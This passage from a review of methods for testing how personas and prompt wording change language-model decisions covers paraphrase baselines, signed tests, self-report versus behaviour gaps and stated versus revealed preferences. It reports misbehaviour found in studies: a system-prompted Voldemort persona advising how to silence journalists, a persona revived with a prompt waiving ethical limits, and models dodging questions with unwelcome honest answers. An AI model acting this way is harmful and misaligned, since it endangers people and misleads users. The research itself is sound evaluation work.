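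The JSD between the two distributions registers the change, at 0.021 bits. So do the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities:

before the edit: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

after the edit: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

To test whether the edit moves the model further than a paraphrase does, Yang and colleagues compute a difference for each item i:

Dᵢ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased).

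If the paraphrase moves the same question from 0.95 to 0.92, its JSD is 0.003 bits and Dᵢ is 0.018. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the mean Dᵢ across all items is above zero.

A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so the tester compares two flip rates with a bootstrap. She draws items with replacement until the sample is as large as the dataset, keeping each original together with its edited and paraphrased versions. She then computes both flip rates and subtracts the paraphrase's rate from the edit's. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of resamples in which the edit flipped no more answers than the paraphrase.

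Neither of these tests detects direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression. They code each edit as d = +1 or −1, for example +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and fit

Δᵢ = β·dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the log odds after the edit minus the log odds under the baseline. In the example above, Δᵢ is 1.73 − 2.44 = −0.71. The coefficient β is the average push in the coded direction, and shifts that point in random directions tend to cancel.

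In simulations, the paired test on JSD or KL detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them only about 5 percent of the time, as expected by chance. Two other measures of agreement between paired answers, mutual information and the phi coefficient, did no better than the flip rate, and they failed completely on a question the model answered yes 99 times out of 100. When there was no effect, the tests' false positive rate averaged 4.3 percent. However, the simulated effects shifted each item in a random direction, so these figures don't show how well the tests detect effects that shift all items in the same direction.

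Yang and colleagues also checked that the method is not so strict that it misses an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The flip rates were 87 and 96 percent, far above the paraphrase baseline.

### Which published effects remain

MedPerturb is a set of 100 short patient descriptions. For each patient, a model decides whether to recommend care at home, a visit to a clinic, and resources such as lab tests. The original study reported that changes of gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human clinicians. Yang and colleagues reran it on two Llama models with four edits, which swapped the gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases, or added colorful ones. They compared each edit with the paraphrase baseline on three questions and five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple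 tests, all for colorful language on the smaller model.

The gender edits had no detectable effect against the fixed sentence either, and 98 percent of their paraphrases matched the target size, so a baseline that changed too much text can't explain the null results. With only 100 patients, though, small effects could go undetected. The colorful edits were much harder to match because they often rewrote more than half the text, and many of the paraphrases fell short. But half of them reached at least 97 percent of the target, so the shortfall probably doesn't explain why the flip rate for colorful language was 17 points above the baseline on the question about care at home.

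For Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain medication, Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Five of 28 comparisons between race-and-gender groups showed a significant difference in the probability of refusing treatment. In four of those five, a paraphrase of the same size also had a significant effect. This does not by itself show that rewording explains the differences, because two significant effects can differ in size. The signed regression, which compares the effects directly, estimated the disadvantage of Asian men relative to white men at 0.087 log-odds units against the fixed sentence, which was significant, and at 0.004 against the paraphrase, which was not.

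The method does find bias where researchers expect it. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by occupation. They swapped the gender in each and asked Qwen3-32B which of the two jobs the person held. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography to female consistently lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 (β ≈ −0.5), and chance could not plausibly explain this shift.

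β can be significant even if no decisions changed. If the probability of "professor" is 50 percent, lowering the log odds by half a unit reduces it to 38 percent. But the log odds in this experiment had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so for most biographies the probability was very close to 0 or 1. At log odds of 15, the same half unit changes the probability by about two in ten million. The result is good evidence that the model associates gender with occupation, but also that this association would seldom change the job it names.

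### A placebo for a persona

Yang and colleagues edited facts inside the question, whereas a persona adds text in front of it. A paraphrase of the question is a poor control for a persona because it adds nothing before the question. The closest equivalent of a medical placebo is irrelevant text of the same length as the persona, in the same position.

Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FinPersona-Bench*, used such a control for simulated trading agents. They repeated some agents' mandates, such as preserving capital, after every market update, and gave other agents regulatory boilerplate of equal length at the same point. They concluded that the content of the mandate, rather than its position, produced the effect. But irrelevant text can also have an effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, neutral facts had more than a third as much effect on one model as biographical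 facts did.

Boilerplate doesn't tell the model to be anyone, so it can't separate the effect of caution from the effect of having a persona at all. An irrelevant persona can. For the bank, a reasonable set of conditions would be:

| Condition | Example | What the comparison with the cautious adviser isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant persona | "You are a left-handed financial adviser" | Caution, as distinct from being told to play an adviser |
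| Same persona, reworded | "You are a financial adviser who is cautious" | How much the particular phrasing matters |
| Opposite persona | "You are a daring financial adviser" | Whether the advice moves in the direction the word implies |

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control for rewording, 30 versions of "helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the controls for every model and dataset. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by 38.56 percentage points between the best persona and the worst, a gap that is hard to attribute to phrasing. But developers train these models to behave much like a "helpful assistant", so rewording that persona may affect them less than rewording others would. In the same study, refusal rates differed widely between personas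 with equivalent meanings, such as "gay person" and "homosexual person".

A persona test also needs more than one wording because the same persona prompt precedes every question, so adding questions doesn't average out the quirks of its phrasing. In the medical experiments, each question had its own paraphrase, so the quirks of particular phrases tended to average out over many questions.

Suppose the bank writes ten versions of the cautious persona and ten of the irrelevant one, and tries each on the same large set of clients. The cautious versions recommend shares to 52 percent of clients on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between versions. The irrelevant versions average 66 percent, with a standard deviation of 6. The difference is 14 points, with a standard error of √(8²/10 + 6²/10), or 3.2 points, so the effect of caution is clear. With only one version of each persona,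 the standard error would be 10 points even with a million clients, and the bank could not tell whether the difference came from the caution or from the wording.

Testers can take some versions of a prompt from published work. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways to write a demographic persona, such as addressing the model directly, describing someone in the third person or staging an interview. This variation matters because persona effects measured under one wording can predict choices poorly under another, as Zhou and colleagues found.

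### Controls that are not neutral

An irrelevant cue or persona can change what a model does. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) gave four models culturally relevant and irrelevant cues, and the responses of all except GPT-4 varied significantly with both. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) told nine models that they had a certain name or favorite color before giving them tasks such as mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure uses the lowest score among many irrelevant personas, so it overstates the effect of a typical one, but irrelevant details often lowered accuracy in every model.

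Placebos can change answers as much as the real condition does. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate how offensive texts were on a five-point scale. Stating a gender, race, age, occupation and education changed the ratings by 0.19 points on average. Stating placebo attributes (height, star sign, house number, hobby and favorite color) changed them by 0.20 to 0.28, depending on the height. Schäfer and colleagues still consider the demographic effects more systematic, because the placebo effects showed no pattern across attributes. But they averaged absolute changes, which can't show whether the ratings moved consistently up or down.

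Which details are irrelevant also depends on the task. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, gave models personas that liked or disliked risk and found that this changed which color of phone case they chose. Giving the persona a preference for muted colors also made several models less willing to take a risky sales region. A favorite color would therefore be a bad placebo for the bank's cautious adviser, because a liking for gray could make the advice more cautious and hide part of the effect. Using several unrelated placebos would at least reveal such a case.

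Paraphrases can also be flawed. One of Yang and colleagues' successful matches pairs a "somewhat" intense ache with a "fairly" intense one, which a doctor might think is worse. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases written by two language models and found the quality inconsistent. When asked only to turn active sentences into passive ones, the models sometimes added synonyms or deleted relevant content. An automatic filter didn't solve this, as the human judges considered only 43 percent of the voice changes it accepted to be valid.

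In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 writing styles and instructed them to keep every fact. One auditing model found a material change of fact in 3.3 percent of the rewrites and another found one in 11.7 percent, but the two models rarely flagged the same rewrites.

When paraphrases change the meaning of a prompt, some of the variation in the baseline is a proper response to new information. The baseline then overstates the effect of rewording, and the test may miss a real effect of the condition. Paraphrases of personas are especially likely to change the meaning. "Careful", "prudent" and "risk-averse" all seem close to "cautious", but a careful adviser might check the figures twice and still recommend shares. A tester could have judges who don't know the results rate how much risk the adviser in each version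 should accept, and keep only versions with similar ratings.

### When the model is sensitive to everything

A matched baseline can hide a real effect. If a model's output changes a lot with every rewording, a persona or a patient's race may consistently influence the output without changing it more than a paraphrase does.

Yang and colleagues' analysis of 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, shows how this could happen. Describing a person as Black rather than white raised the larger Llama model's log odds of yes by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic contrasts was significant against the paraphrase baseline, but every test measured the size of the change without its direction. A paraphrase that moved half of the scenarios up by one unit and half down by one could have about the same average JSD as a change of race that moved all 70 up by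 one. Yang and colleagues didn't use the signed regression because each contrast compares a category with a reference profile and has no natural opposite. But they had collected the log odds for each contrast and paraphrase, which is enough for a signed comparison.

Ignoring direction can greatly increase the number of items a test needs. Suppose that rewording shifts each item's log odds by a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. The condition under test shifts them by an independent amount drawn from the same distribution, plus a constant 0.5 toward yes. A one-sided signed test against the paraphrases needs about 110 items for an 80 percent chance of detecting the constant shift at the 5 percent level. A test on the squared shifts, which behave much like JSD when shifts are small, needs about 2,200.

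In Priest's study of complaints, one of the systems that decided the remedies gave a probability for each, and Priest measured how far these probabilities moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.021 when the system scored the same text twice, 0.058 when he reversed the order of the options, 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style, and 0.092 between rewrites in different styles. Changing the style therefore added almost nothing to the average distance beyond the effect of rewording. But complaints in an older, more educated or higher-status style consistently received slightly more generous remedies, across rewrites by two different models. The gaps in the rate of monetary remedies on new complaints were at most half a percentage point. Priest explains that an unsigned distance adds up shifts in opposite directions, which would cancel in a signed average.

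A tester who expects a persona to push decisions in a particular direction should choose that direction in advance and use a signed test as the main test. The unsigned test remains useful for effects that nobody predicted. If neither test is significant, the tester cannot distinguish the condition's effect from the effect of rewording with that sample.

A null result against the baseline doesn't make the model safe to use. The smaller DeepSeek model changed 14.9 percent of its answers when the patient's gender changed, which is a serious fault whether gender or rewording caused it. The baseline helps to identify the remedy, since correcting a gender bias would do little for a model that also changes its diagnosis when "somewhat" becomes "fairly". For the bank, if the cautious persona changes the advice no more than a left-handed persona does, the advice may still have become safer, but a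 later rewording of the prompt could undo the improvement.

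## What models say about themselves under a persona, and what they then do

The easiest way to check a persona is to ask the model about itself. The bank could ask its cautious adviser to rate the statement "I see myself as someone who is cautious" from 1 to 5, and the model would probably answer 5. But it could give that answer just because its prompt contains the word "cautious", so the rating is useful only if it predicts which portfolio the model recommends.

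### Questionnaires and conduct in twelve models

Han and colleagues compared how twelve instruction-tuned models described themselves with how they behaved. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model filled in two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control.

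The first tests used no personas and covered risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion). Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction known from research on people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction.

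Han and colleagues then added personas for two traits, agreeableness and self-regulation. Based on research on people, an agreeable persona should give way to others more often, and a self-regulated persona should take fewer risks.

The risk task is a card game with 32 face-down cards. The prompt gives the number of good cards, the number of bad cards and what each is worth. Good cards add points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model replies with the number of cards to turn over. In the conformity task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then gets the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Its score is the share of dilemmas on which it changes its answer.

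The personas were written in three styles. The first described the model directly, as in "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The second instructed it to match a first-person description, and the third instructed it to adopt an identity and keep strictly to it. Each style had three sets of adjectives, so the results don't depend on a single wording.

### What the regression measures

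A tester would normally ask how much the persona changes a score. Han and colleagues reversed the question and asked how well a score reveals whether the persona was present. They fitted a logistic regression,

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α + βz + controls,

where p is the probability that a run included the persona and z is the score, in standard deviations from its mean. The controls account for the model, the temperature and variations in the prompt. If β is zero, the score gives no information about the persona. Otherwise, each additional standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^β.

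| Persona | Score | β across the three styles | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Switching to the user's answer | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

If half the runs include the agreeable persona, a run that scores one standard deviation higher on self-reported agreeableness has at least a 97 percent chance of being one of them. One standard deviation more switching raises that chance from 50 percent to at most 58 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the regressions on self-reports used all six traits together and those on behavior used a single score, but the gap is far too large for this difference to explain.

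The personas had some effect on behavior. The link between the agreeable persona and switching had p below 0.001 in at least one of the three styles. A β of 0.32 means that the averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread in both conditions. In a summary for ICML 2026, Han and colleagues describe the personas' effect on behavior as "much weaker" than their effect on self-description. That fits the numbers better than their earlier statement that persona prompts steer only self-reports.

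### What the two tasks could miss

The contrast arises partly because the questionnaire is easy to satisfy. A prompt that describes the model as "disciplined, organized, focused" uses almost the same words as a questionnaire on conscientiousness. The self-regulation persona raised self-reported conscientiousness (β of 4.2 to 4.8) more than it raised self-regulation itself. Models would produce this pattern if they matched adjectives in the prompt to statements in the questionnaire.

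The card task, on the other hand, leaves little room for a persona, because the prompt tells the model to maximize its points. With b bad cards, a gain of g for each good card and a loss of L for a bad one, turning another card after k good ones pays on average when

(32 − k − b) · g > b · L.

With one bad card, a gain of 10 and a loss of 250, this holds for k below 6, so the best choice is 6 or 7 cards. A disciplined player and a reckless one would give the same answer if both did the calculation and followed the instruction. The models had to reply with only a number and may not have calculated anything, but the instruction still competed with the persona.

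The conformity score has a different limitation, since it doesn't take the model's first answer into account. If a compassionate persona reversed the model's judgment on every dilemma and the model then kept to its new judgments, the score would show no effect. The prompt also asks for the most ethical answer, which gives even an agreeable character a reason not to give in.

Both tasks also rely on links between traits and behavior that are weak in people. A follow-up by members of the same team, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), notes that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed 0.20 in humans. The researchers therefore also asked eleven models about the behavior itself, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the models' answers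 correlated with their behavior at 0.40 on average across the card, conformity and honesty tasks, similar to the correlation found in people. The strongest correlation for any Big Five trait was only 0.06 or 0.07.

Much of this agreement depended on having the questions and the task in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, from 0.22 to 0.12 for the card task, and from 0.47 to −0.07 for conformity. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the last result to priming, in which a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. On this account, the questionnaire itself influences the model's later behaviour, so a tester who gives it before the task in the same conversation may create the consistency she finds.

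Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 varied character descriptions in place of small changes to the settings. The characters made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task, but they didn't restore the correlation between self-reports and behavior in any model that had lost it. The researchers warn that customized models may describe themselves distinctively without behaving distinctively. However, the correlation would also be near zero if all 30 characters changed how often a model conformed, but in ways its self-reports didn't track.

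Noise also lowers the correlation. If repeated measurements of self-report correlate at r₁ and repeated measurements of behavior at r₂, a perfect underlying link would appear as a correlation of only √(r₁ · r₂). For the card task, self-reports correlated at 0.23 between the two kinds of session and behavior at 0.41, which gives a ceiling of about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.12 is still low, but it should be compared with 0.31 rather than 1.

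Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't reason at length before answering. *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, a small replication by the blogger haliseker, included deliberations of up to 700 words and still found a correlation of about −0.02 between self-reported agreeableness and sycophancy. This is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that longer reasoning brings models' self-reports closer to their behavior.

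### Personas that do change conduct

Personas can change behavior despite the null result on two tasks, as they did for one of the twelve models in a different task. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had Llama-3.3-70B choose among nine locations, where higher-numbered ones offered more reward and a greater risk of attack by a predator. Without a persona, its average location was 4.26. With personas that stated an attitude toward risk and an intention to seek or avoid it, the average was 3.11 for the risk-averse version and 7.18 for the risk-seeking one. The predator caught the risk-averse agents in 14.5 percent of trials and the risk-seeking agents in 58.1 percent.

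Okada and colleagues chose these personas from eight variants because their effects were well separated, so the shift is larger than arbitrary risk personas would produce. The personas also came close to telling the model what to choose. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated race to develop AI, where moving from the lowest-risk to the highest-risk persona raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. It describes such a persona as a strong policy prompt, not as evidence that the model has a stable preference.

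This fits the weak effects Han and colleagues found. An intention to seek risk almost determines a move in the foraging task, but "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" doesn't indicate how many cards to turn over. The bank's cautious adviser falls in between, since "cautious" suggests bonds only indirectly.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, tried to make the comparison fairer by testing their tasks on people first. They kept a scenario only if participants' decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores for the relevant trait. Eleven scenarios remained after three rounds of revision, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.54. In each, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as an allocation of points, and then explains it in about 50 words. Another model, GPT-5.4, converts both into a trait score from 1 to 5.

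Fourteen models, most of them newer than those in the earlier study, played personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on each trait. For twelve of them, decisions were further from the target than self-reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-reports missed the target by 0.313 points on average, and its decisions missed by 0.537. These results, from tasks with a demonstrated link to the trait, support the claim that models describe a persona more faithfully than they act it out.

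But the same figures imply that the personas moved the decision scores. A model whose score stayed fixed anywhere between 2 and 4 would miss the two targets by an average of 1 point, and all fourteen models missed by less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed by an average of 0.537 points, so its scores under the high and low personas must have been at least 2 − 2 × 0.537 = 0.93 points apart, nearly half the intended distance.

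Some of that movement may come from the wording, because the judge read the reason as well as the number. Yang, Miao and colleagues found that the judge agreed closely with human raters, but the raters had read the reasons too. Comparing the numbers alone would show how much of the 0.93 points came from the decision.

The researchers also had each model name its traits, identify those relevant to the situation and plan a matching action before deciding. Across thirteen models, this reduced the gap between self-report and decision by 21 percent on average, though each comparison used only one run. On the seven models where they tried alternatives, reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap about four fifths as much. Part of the gap may therefore arise because a model can describe its persona but doesn't apply it to the case at hand.

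A model can have a small gap between its self-reports and its decisions without being consistent, if both stay near the middle of the scale. For this reason, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model without a persona had a smaller gap than the human participants (0.189 against 0.445).

### Four ways to produce Voldemort

Questionnaires measure traits, but a persona can also be a named character. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how fully a model takes on a character's identity and how much its behavior shifts. The test has 30 items, each a prompt or short series of prompts with a scoring guide, and GPT-4.1 judges the responses.

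Persona-Adoption Depth (PAD) combines five measures of identity, including how often the model introduces itself as the character, whether it admits to playing a role, and whether it stays in character when a user asks it to step out. Value Drift (VD) combines six measures. Five concern the model's responses to harmful requests and moral questions, and the sixth concerns whether it claims knowledge its character couldn't have. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

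Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, in four ways. They put 32 biographical examples in the prompt, wrote a system prompt, and fine-tuned two versions of the model (trained them further on examples). One fine-tuned version always played Voldemort, and the other did so only when certain tags surrounded the prompt. They checked the judge by having Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same answers.

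| Method | PAD | VD | VD, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, always active | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the one with a system prompt recommended turning the public against the journalists.

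The wording of the system prompt also affected behavior more than it affected identity. Four versions that told the model to stay in character, or to answer as Voldemort would, produced VDs between 0.56 and 0.66. The bare sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." produced a PAD of 0.85 but a VD of only 0.18. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the instruction to answer in character brings the character's values into the model's behavior. They tested only one character and one bare version, but its VD was well below those of the other four. If the same holds for the bank, "You are a cautious financial adviser" may need a second sentence telling the model to decide as such an adviser would.

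PAD depended on the model as much as on the method. With the system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached a PAD of 0.96, close to GPT-4.1, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.35. Claude rarely refused the identity questions but often answered them as its usual assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training of Claude's character makes it less likely to adopt other personas. That is plausible, but their test compares finished models, so it can't isolate the cause.

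Berczi and colleagues also tested two personas that others had discovered. One was Thor, a self-described AI that had emerged in models from the UK AI Security Institute after training made them misaligned. When they brought it back with a system prompt that waived ethical limits, the model named itself Thor in all eight samples and refused all 40 harmful requests. With only eight samples, the true rate at which it names itself Thor could be as low as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Most of the other combinations of model, persona and method also had only eight samples per question.

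### What Value Drift leaves out

Value Drift (VD) mainly counts movement toward harm. A Marie Curie persona produced a high PAD and a VD near zero, which Berczi and colleagues attribute to how they built the measure. Even if the persona had changed all of the model's career advice, VD would have stayed near zero as long as the advice was harmless. The bank's cautious adviser would also score about zero, whether it recommended shares to 70 percent of clients or to 30 percent. A low VD therefore shows that a persona did not make the model more harmful, but the model's decisions may still have changed.

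Berczi and colleagues plotted VD against PAD and found no cases of high drift with low adoption. In their results, behavior shifted far toward harm only when the model had also taken on the identity. This might reassure a supervisor, because it suggests that asking a model who it is would reveal a dangerous persona.

The region may be empty because they didn't explore it. Apart from the plain models used for comparison, every case began with an attempt to give the model a character. None used an instruction that changed decisions without mentioning a character, as the bank's line about fund commissions would. The model could follow that line and still describe itself as an ordinary assistant, and VD would probably miss the change too, since it wasn't designed to detect biased fund recommendations.

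Berczi and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on how they worded their questions. Early versions of some questions were leading. One probe asked a fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself, and scored whether it presented itself as a subordinate aide. The rate was 0.80 with the leading wording and 0.00 with an open one. On another item, Voldemort's in-character rationalizations fell from 0.94 to 0.55 with the open wording. The headline scores use the open wordings, which is safer because a model playing a role tends to go along with whatever the question implies about that role.

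One of Berczi and colleagues' transcripts, which they present as moral erosion over several turns, doesn't by itself show that the conversation made the model more likely to comply. In it, Voldemort refuses a request about dangerous chemicals early on and later gives advice on suppressing the press. But the two requests differ, and the system-prompt version also gave advice on silencing journalists when asked only once.

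### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have long distinguished between stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what they choose. For example, a shopper may say in a survey that she prefers organic food and then buy the cheaper kind.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, test whether language models act on the principles they endorse. They ask a general question in ten paraphrases and record how often the model favors a principle, then count how often it chooses the matching option in concrete scenarios. The deviation is the absolute difference between the two frequencies. Over 23 general questions, it averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model endorsed a principle 90 percent of the time in general, a deviation of 0.371 would mean it followed the principle in about 53 percent of the scenarios.

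In one scenario, the prompt told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter and asked it to choose between two women, one better-looking and the other with a higher income. It chose the better-looking one. When the prompt said it was Kate and the candidates were men, it chose the one with the higher income. Asked why, the model cited compatibility and long-term stability, not Kate's gender. A very short persona had apparently changed the decision, but the second prompt also changed the candidates' names, so the comparison needs the kind of control that a reworded prompt provides.

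Some of these deviations aren't real contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. Gu and colleagues recorded a deviation when it declined to swerve into two people, but someone can consistently accept one death to save five and reject two. In another case, the general question about dating asked what people prioritize, which calls for a belief about others rather than a preference.

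Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that such scenarios are hypothetical and so don't reveal preferences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise equal one about 14 percent of the time. The conformity task can't detect this form of sycophancy because it doesn't let the model avoid a question.

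It's unclear whether a tedious task is a burden to a model in the way that spending money is to a shopper. But the choice in this design leads to an action, unlike the choice in a hypothetical dilemma. The bank's model could be tested similarly by having it place an order in a simulated account instead of saying which portfolio it would pick.

### Allowing the model to say "it depends"

The gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers the tester allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in 24 models using 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. For stated preferences, they asked the models which of two values should take priority. For revealed preferences, they had the models choose an action in each of 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for the values that action supports. Each method produced a ranking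 of the 16 values for each model. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Earlier tests forced the model to pick one side both times. Mahajan and colleagues also let it answer that the two sides were equal or that the choice depended on the situation, and left those neutral answers out of the rankings.

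| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Correlation varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Correlation rises in most models, to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Correlation near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore look inconsistent or fairly consistent, depending on which answers it is allowed to give. When forced to choose between two values, a model with no firm view must still pick one, and its choice may depend on the order of the options. These arbitrary answers add noise to the ranking, and neutral options remove much of it. When the dilemmas also include neutral options, many models choose them so often that the revealed ranking is based on only the few decisions that remain.

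Neither change shows how large the true gap is. The rise to 0.7 is partly a selection effect, because the remaining comparisons are those where the model's preference was clearest. The fall to zero doesn't show that the models abandoned their values, because a neutral answer to a hard dilemma may be consistent with those values. The relation between capability and consistency also depends on the format. Among 16 models, more capable ones were no more consistent when both choices were forced (a correlation of −0.20, p = 0.47), but they were more consistent when neutral answers were allowed only for stated preferences (0.58, p = 0.02).

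Gu and colleagues had the same problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked it to choose one of two options, and it did so in concrete scenarios, but about 84 percent of its answers to general questions were neutral, so they dropped it from their comparison.

This matters for persona tests because a persona may change how often a model declines to choose. Suppose the bank's model recommends shares to 70 percent of clients without the prompt. With the cautious prompt, it would ask 40 percent of clients for more information if it could, and recommend shares to 70 percent of the rest. A forced choice might show no change, although the prompt would have changed what happens to 40 percent of clients. The bank should therefore offer the model a neutral option both with and without the prompt, and count it as a separate decision.

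Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could close the gap. The prompt listed the model's own stated ranking of the 16 values and told it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. Earlier research that they cite found that alignment improved by about 23 percent when the list had three values but only about 4 percent when it had six.

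The prompt did change some decisions, since the correlation couldn't have fallen otherwise, but by the researchers' measure the changes often went in the wrong direction. The dilemmas don't state the values at stake, and another model had labeled them, so a model that followed the ranking faithfully but identified different values in a dilemma would also have scored badly.

### Short choices and long answers

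In most of these tests, the model answers with a letter, a number or a yes or no, while users often receive a page of text. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and Nair and Wang used its choices to measure how strongly it favored each of 301 values. For long answers, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma, most important first, and they ranked values by how early they appeared on average.

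The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Preferences from answers with five arguments were also a poor match for those from longer answers, while preferences from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better, especially on the everyday dilemmas. Training the models to follow instructions improved consistency only modestly.

Besides length, the two formats differ in what they measure. The short format records which action the model chose, while the long format records the order of its arguments, with GPT-4o deciding which values each argument expressed. A model could recommend telling the truth and still begin with the case for privacy. In the long format, the model was also asked to order its arguments by preference, so that order is partly another stated preference. A fairer comparison would apply one coding rule to both formats and record which action the long answer finally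 recommends.

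## Choices in games and tasks where the decision can be scored

When a model has to pick one move from a fixed list, researchers can use the move itself as the label, without having to judge whether a worried paragraph amounts to a recommendation. A program can check whether the move was legal and often how good it was. This helps because the prose around a choice can mislead even in a game. *Persona Vectors in Games* found that models' rhetoric and strategy sometimes diverged when researchers changed the models' activations directly.

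A list of moves also has drawbacks. It seldom includes "it depends", and a game tests skill as well as character. A model that doesn't attack when a prompt tells it to may have ignored the prompt, or it may not have worked out which move was an attack.

### Four prompts for the same chess positions

*Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* used 199 chess positions and four prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others described an aggressive player, a defensive player and a beginner who thinks mainly about material (the value of the pieces on the board). The model received each position with a list of legal moves, and a program then compared the model's choice with the results of a search four half-moves deep. Separate positions work better than whole games because one early difference in a game would change every later position.

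The aggressive prompt produced the same move as the neutral prompt in 26.0 percent of positions, the defensive prompt in 17.0 percent and the beginner prompt in 29.5 percent. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how often two runs of the neutral prompt produce the same move. If the model divides its choices 40/30/20/10 among four moves, two runs match 30 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so 29.5 percent would indicate no effect. If it plays its most frequent move 95 percent of the time, two runs match about 90 percent of the time, and 29.5 percent would indicate a very large effect.

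The abstract gives no such figure for the neutral prompt, either repeated or reworded. The study used 800 calls, about one per position for each prompt, so there was no second neutral move to compare with. At a temperature of zero, the model would nearly always repeat its move under the same neutral prompt, so the more important comparison would be with a reworded one.

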